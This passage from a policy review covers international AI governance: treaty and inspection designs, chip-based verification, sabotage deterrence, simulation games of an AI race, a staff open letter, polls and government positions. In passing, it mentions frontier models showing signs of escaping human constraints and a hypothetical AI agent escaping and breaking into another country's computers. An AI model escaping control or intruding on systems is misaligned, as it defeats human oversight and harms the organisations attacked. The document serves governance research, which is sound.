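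The two governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this feasible. They recognise that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the current race could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

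The design protects secrets unevenly. Inspectors could not take data away, and the technical body's staff would read sensitive material under supervision. But the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, unfiltered. The approved list reduces the harm, because code that contains only approved methods reveals little new, but training data could still be valuable. Military and intelligence sites could also have less intrusive inspections, which would make them attractive places for a covert project.

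Each country would accept up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, far more than the three or seven that the test-ban negotiators disagreed over. However, each inspection would need the consent of every member of the governing council. The council would begin with only the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious but would not prove a violation, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors shows.

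In a version presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead, could leak sensitive information and lacks political support. They reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A government that considers the danger remote would have little reason to sign. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, and adding restrictions as political support grows.

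### Institutions modelled on nuclear energy

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge prefers to regulate frontier training instead of stopping it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes four institutions that could support one another:

1. National regulators would require a risk assessment before each frontier training run, and might later have to approve the run. They would also audit data centres and decide whether a high-risk model was safe to release.
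2. An international agency would help countries to share the benefits of AI and check that they followed common safeguards. Unlike the authority that the United States proposed in 1946, it would not control the dangerous work itself.
3. Under a chip agreement, only countries that followed the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. A registry and random audits would help to catch smugglers.
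4. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at highly secure sites. They would begin with a pilot, absorb other projects later, and then seek agreements with adversaries.

An auditor could inspect a data centre by sending a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. This would protect secrets because the auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use. The auditor would need further evidence to show what a busy chip was doing.

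Access to chips is the main reason to join the agreement. Many steps in chipmaking depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This concentration gives the agreement power over countries that cannot make advanced chips, but much less over the United States, whose companies design most of them. China is the hardest case, because it makes some of its own chips and the allied project would seek an agreement with it only at the end.

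Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on larger training runs. If better algorithms or widely dispersed training ended that dependence, the case for all four institutions would be much weaker.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state might also hold back because it expects its rivals to wreck its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would first try covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists data centres and the energy infrastructure that powers them among the targets.

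One design relies on threats of sabotage and needs no treaty or inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway and should therefore try to make those threats more stable.

Deterrence works only if each state can tell how close its rivals are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard this is. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also expresses doubt that a great power would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show that researchers inside have found a better training method.

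Suppose, using invented figures, that a government would lose 100 if a rival built superintelligence and 20 from retaliation if it attacked first. If an attack were sure to succeed, the government would gain by attacking whenever it thought the chance of a breakthrough was above 20%. Because of secrecy, it might estimate 30% for a harmless data centre and attack without cause, or estimate 10% for a real project and do nothing. A state with a harmless data centre would therefore benefit from letting rivals inspect it, so deterrence may need some of the inspections it was supposed to avoid.

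*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The strict security that Aschenbrenner recommends to prevent theft would push states toward this situation.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the limits states must not cross are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could prevent progress. MIRI's own draft treaty still keeps force in reserve. It gathers chips at known sites partly so that other countries could watch those sites more easily and, in a crisis, attack them.

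### Preparing before agreeing on limits

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published 23 recommendations in August 2026 in response to a letter in which AI company employees asked for the means to slow automated AI research. IFP wants the government and companies to plan thresholds for dangerous levels of automation, but it does not call for a slowdown now. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into safety work, defences against misuse or useful products.

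IFP wants companies to publish much more about how they use AI for research, including how often people review the AI's work, how far internal models surpass public ones and how they divide their compute. It thinks leading American and Chinese developers already know most of the general technical facts, so publishing those would not change the balance between them. It argues that the public interest in figures about individual companies outweighs the commercial harm of publishing them. But Charnock and colleagues warn that such figures could still speed up the race.

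These disclosures would be voluntary. The only things IFP would require companies to publish are their risk frameworks and the principles they train models to follow, though companies would also have to report incidents to the government. IFP points out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require incident reports within 72 hours and confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

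Verification technology needs the most preparation because barely 50 people in the world work on it, even by optimistic counts. IFP proposes a consortium of government, companies and charities to build test equipment and eventually a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It would also run a contest that would be a harder test than most laboratory studies. Each team would receive a small cluster of real AI chips and sign mock agreements with the others, and could win prizes by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated.

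IFP also wanted the United States to use its planned September 2026 talks with China to develop shared guidelines for managing risk. The two governments would discuss which verification tools to use and whether to inspect each other or rely on a third party. Meanwhile, American intelligence agencies would collect more information about Chinese AI, and the US government would tighten controls on chip exports. IFP thinks such policies could, in the best case, extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years.

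This is easier for Washington to accept than Plan A, because the United States keeps its lead instead of giving it up. China may be less willing to cooperate with a country that is cutting off its chips. IFP replies that a larger lead would give the United States more influence in negotiations, and that the Cold War superpowers cooperated on nuclear weapons while competing elsewhere. IFP also expects dangerous capabilities to reach Chinese companies eventually, which would give China its own reason to manage the risks.

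A slow approach could make a later halt harder to verify. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how developers train new ones. According to IFP, Anthropic's models already outperform humans given the same amount of time on one AI research task, which is to make AI training faster.

### Forty-three games of an AI race

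Simulation games offer some evidence about how people might behave in a race or under an agreement. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games predate the current American laws and embedded assessments.

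Most games had 8 to 12 players, although five conference games had 20 to 60. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and other groups. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to do so.

Four teams played the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represented two years, and in it a team chose up to two actions and divided its research effort between projects. Teams made these choices without seeing the others', and could keep both their actions and their research allocations secret. A facilitator decided what happened, often by rolling dice. Teams could win by gaining military, cyber or political power, and usually raced to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A final dice roll normally decided whether that AI was safe.

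Stealing weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across the games. Its exact frequency is hard to establish because the facilitators completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

Secrecy had the greatest effect near the end. Leading teams sometimes discovered that a rival had stolen their work, which could turn a stable lead into a close and dangerous race. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Hendrycks and colleagues predict this response, but in those games the risk of attack had not deterred the leader. The facilitators also noticed that a public military buildup could cause less instability than a cyber buildup, which teams often kept secret.

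Even when teams made all their research public, a race between the companies almost always developed. This counts against Plan A's claim that sharing algorithms would remove much of the motive to race, though Plan A would also limit compute and the pace of research.

In only a few games did the teams agree to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team privately whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator also offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed over imminent safety concerns, even though many of the players knew about the risks.

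The best outcomes usually involved early cooperation and years of building trust. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that an agreement should also guarantee each country's independence, whichever wins the race. Otherwise a country falling behind may see a rival's success as a threat to its existence, even if the AI is safe.

### How far to trust the games

The 43 games are useful for finding ways an agreement might fail. For example, they show how a theft discovered late can undo years of restraint, which negotiators might overlook if they considered only the agreement's rules. The games cannot show how often this would happen in reality.

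The rules encouraged some of the behaviour. Teams had cyber power to spend, could act in secret and could win by gaining power over others. A player who broke an agreement risked losing the game but faced no risk of war or prison. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders is weak evidence about China.

The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' actions, wrote the study, and regularly shared lessons with one another. They excluded from the study any games played with a set of policy options they introduced in 2023. Start-ups had no team of their own in the game, although companies such as OpenAI went on to lead much of the field.

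The study did not compare similar groups playing with and without inspections, so it cannot isolate the effect of transparency. Researchers could isolate it by giving similar groups the same scenario and changing only what each team can see. IFP's contest would add real chips and real rewards for cheating, but it could not reproduce the pressure on a president who believes a rival is months from superintelligence.

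## What AI staff, the public and governments say they would accept

AI staff, voters and governments have said what oversight they would accept, and most of them want more of it. But nearly all of their statements are about checks by their own country or friendly countries, and someone who wants an American auditor inside OpenAI may still refuse a Chinese one.

### The July 2026 staff letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short open letter about the automation of AI research. They warned that AI might soon advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately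 pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow down, although ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it as a call for a slowdown. Some signatories wanted to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Dean Ball, who proposed the four disclosure measures of 2024 with Kokotajlo and now works at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

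The letter had 1,324 signatures when the blogger Simon Willison described it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* used an early count and staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% of all staff at the three companies. The other 96% may have disagreed, missed the letter or preferred not to take a public position. The signatures show that many senior people hold this view, but not how common it is among staff.

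OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the staff letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it isn't a protest by employees against their employers. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that staff letters work best when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return. This letter puts pressure on Washington instead, and the signatures don't oblige any company to disclose anything.

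Fortune called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and IFP complained that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims. Nate Soares of MIRI objected to its mention of stronger oversight, asking, "Oversight might sound nice, but how does it solve the problem?" He wanted a plain statement that the world may need to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate, because it let people sign despite disagreeing about how great the danger was and whether it was time to act. That made the letter more impressive politically but less useful as evidence of what its signatories would accept.

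A few signatories were more specific about openness. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with more transparency within the United States about training, internal deployment, risks and safeguards, because the public cannot make democratic decisions without that information. Wolfe thought an international race would also require agreements that countries could verify. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

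"International" does not necessarily include China. Six weeks before the letter appeared, Amodei attended a private lunch with world leaders at the G7 summit in France. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), a source told CNBC that Amodei had proposed cooperation on access to frontier models and trade in chips that would exclude China. He could consistently want China in a pacing agreement and out of the chip trade, but it is unclear from his signature whether he would admit Chinese inspectors to Anthropic.

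### Polls on disclosure and independent checks

Americans strongly support outside checks on AI companies. The most relevant survey questions come from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and a 2025 Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

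| Poll | People asked | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Do you support making AI companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Do you support compulsory third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Do you support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
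| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), 2025 | US adults | Who should test AI systems for safety before release? (Several answers possible) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |

The Gallup answers suggest that people would like more than one layer of checks and trust the company's own layer least. Similarly, 74% in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought the rules AI companies propose for themselves mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public.

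### How the wording changes the answer

The 89% figures probably overstate how settled these opinions are, because Verasight's published answers add up to 100% with no unsure responses. When the AI Policy Institute asked about compulsory safety testing before release, 71% were in favour, 13% were against and the rest were not sure. Verasight did let people say they were unsure when it asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

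Support also depends on the alternative offered. In one AI Policy Institute poll, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

Small differences in a poll's wording can also affect support for slowing AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults what American AI companies should do about the speed of development, and 55% said slow down or stop. About a week later, Quinnipiac offered the options of slowing down or stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one of them. Quinnipiac's wording included a reason for the delay and a condition for ending it.

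Naming a politician may have a similar effect. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 572 of 750 Republican voters (76%) supported government testing of AI before release, which the question described as a plan President Trump was considering. A month later, 65% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported national security testing of the most capable models. The samples and questions also differed, so Trump's name may explain only part of the gap.

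None of the questions in the table mentions the main argument for secrecy, that published results could help a rival or an attacker. The only drawback they mention is slower development. The polls are therefore good evidence that people want someone independent to check AI companies, but weaker evidence that they would choose publication over a confidential report to an auditor.

### Safety rules and the race with China

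Most Americans want both safety rules and an American lead. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found a similar share, with 77% of 3,488 adults calling American leadership at least somewhat important, though only 43% called it extremely or very important.

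Poll results are less consistent when people have to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, but it gives no percentages for this question. In a September Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Questions about losing a lead may also confuse many people, since only 12% of Pew's respondents thought the United States was ahead of China and 36% thought it was behind.

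The race matters less to people when they can rate each goal separately. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

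People who support international cooperation mostly want to work with friendly countries. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% favoured coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. In the Gallup survey, 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies and 14% alone. About three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to keep AI from America's adversaries. That would be hard to combine with Plan A's publication of nearly all research.

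In a 2026 survey by the think tank American Compass, Americans opposed selling China the most advanced chips, but by 66% to 12% they wanted Trump to seek a deal for closer economic cooperation rather than take a hard line. An agreement to exchange evidence of compliance but no technology might therefore be easier to defend to voters than one that shared algorithms.

The closest evidence on international enforcement comes from a University of Maryland survey about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human decision. After being given arguments for and against the treaty, 74% favoured it and an international agency to enforce it, even though most found it convincing that such limits could give enemies an advantage. People may feel differently about an agency that inspects a commercial laboratory, where most of the work is unrelated to weapons.

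None of these questions is about whether Chinese inspectors should enter American data centres. A pollster could ask half a sample about American auditors, and the other half about a deal in which American and Chinese inspectors visit each other's sites. The difference between the two groups would measure how much support depends on who does the checking.

### The British, American and Chinese governments

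The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made the broadest offer. On 30 November 2026 he called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

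A government might welcome independent checks by a domestic auditor but refuse them from a team of foreign inspectors. Britain would also give up less than the United States or China, whose companies develop most of the leading models. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain is asking other countries to accept principles that it has not yet written into a dedicated law of its own.

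The American position is less clear. In June 2026 the administration opposed global AI standards but saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The same month, Trump and the heads of AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards, as Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported from the G7. The two positions are compatible if the administration mainly objects to standards that other countries write.

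In September Trump defended the race by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", though he also said the country could have guardrails. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that the bad elements of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These statements leave room for voluntary measures like the White House accord, but a treaty with intrusive inspections would be much harder to reconcile with them.

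China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development onwards (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). Such a law could give Chinese officials more information about Chinese laboratories, but it would not give that information to foreign governments.

The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative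 Chinese outlet.

The essay weakens the argument that Chinese officials do not take these risks seriously, but not Friedman's objection that they could understand the danger and still refuse a deal. A government may also back away from inspections once it considers being inspected itself, as the United States did in the missile talks of the 1980s.

### Fourteen rounds of unofficial talks

China and the United States already talk about AI risks. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in May 2026 their leaders agreed to start a new official dialogue. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019. Scholars and retired officers can explore ideas in such talks without committing their governments.

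Each side has published project reports and three reports on AI terms. Definitions are a modest result after almost seven years, but two governments must agree on what counts as a large training run before they can declare theirs to each other.

In June 2026 the Tsinghua team published its own essays, separate from any joint findings with Brookings (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, wants more expert talks on frontier risks, joint discussions of safety testing, and better channels for communicating about major AI incidents. Xiao fears that a government could mistake another country's AI failure for a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese company's computers, for example, Washington could use such a channel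 to explain what had happened. It would have to admit the failure to a rival, but could do so without letting anyone into the laboratory.

Sun Chenghao, another member of the team, is cautious about anything more intrusive. Sun writes that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be "difficult to achieve in the near term", and that the two countries lack trust and would have trouble verifying an agreement. Sun would start with less sensitive subjects and build on Xi Jinping and Joe Biden's 2024 agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons.

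It is doubtful that frontier laboratories count as a less sensitive subject. In the same collection, Lu Chuanying describes artificial general intelligence as a matter of "paramount strategic importance". If both governments see it that way, Sun's warning about strategic capabilities applies to the companies trying to build it.
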